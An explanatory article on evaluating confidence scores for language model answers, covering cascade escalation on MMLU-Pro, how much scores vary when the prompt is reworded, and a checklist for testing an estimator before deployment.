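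Nguyen's cascade also shows why AUROC is a poor guide to the value of escalation. On MMLU-Pro, the local models averaged 35.8% and the cloud model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 78.7%. Escalating the least confident 20% of questions raised accuracy to 45.3%. Escalating a random 20% would give 44.4% on average, so the confidence score added less than one point at that budget and four points at 80%.

Combining signals doesn't guarantee an improvement. For Qwen, a plain average of all the untrained signals had an AUROC of 0.523, compared with 0.714 for the log-probability alone. Weak signals need small weights, and choosing those weights requires graded answers.

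### Scores that change with the wording

A user who gets a confidence of 0.9 and then 0.6 for the same answer can't rely on either. Xia and colleagues measured how much confidence scores varied when they kept a question fixed and reworded the instructions around it. They tested nine generators on four sets of factual questions, using ten versions of the request for an answer and seven of the request for a confidence rating.

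Stated confidence varied most across the seven versions. For one of GPT-4o's answers about a children's television series, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Some of this variation comes from converting the replies to numbers, because the versions included different scales and verbal ratings such as "almost certain". An auxiliary classifier trained on graded answers scored the same answer between 0.28 and 0.32. The classifier was the most stable method overall and had the best Brier score.

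A stable score can also mean that the estimator largely ignores the answer. Xia and colleagues measured how much each method's scores changed when the answer's meaning changed. The auxiliary classifier did worse than random scores on this test. In one example, it gave three wordings of the correct answer, "ovary", scores of 0.80 to 0.93, and gave a wrong answer about the fallopian tubes 0.88. The generator's own probability that its answer was true fell from 1.00 for the correct answer to 0.00 for the wrong one. That measure separated answers best but was sensitive to the instructions.

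The experiment did not reword the questions themselves, which is what real users do. Someone who deploys an estimator therefore has to test that directly, along with several other properties:

- Grade a random sample of recent answers and compare the estimator with stated confidence plus one extra sample. The number of wrong answers limits the precision. If 300 answers contain 15 errors, a small difference in AUROC means little.
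- Compute accuracy and average confidence separately for each language, subject and type of question, since one threshold can suit some of them badly.
- Paraphrase the questions and the instructions, keep only cases where the answer's meaning stays the same, and count how many scores cross the threshold.
- Change one fact in answers known to be correct. An estimator whose scores hardly fall is unsuitable for flagging individual errors.
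- In a cascade, send a small random share of questions to both models whatever the score. Otherwise the log contains the large model's answers only for questions that the cascade chose to escalate, and nobody can measure how often it kept a question that the large model would have answered correctly.
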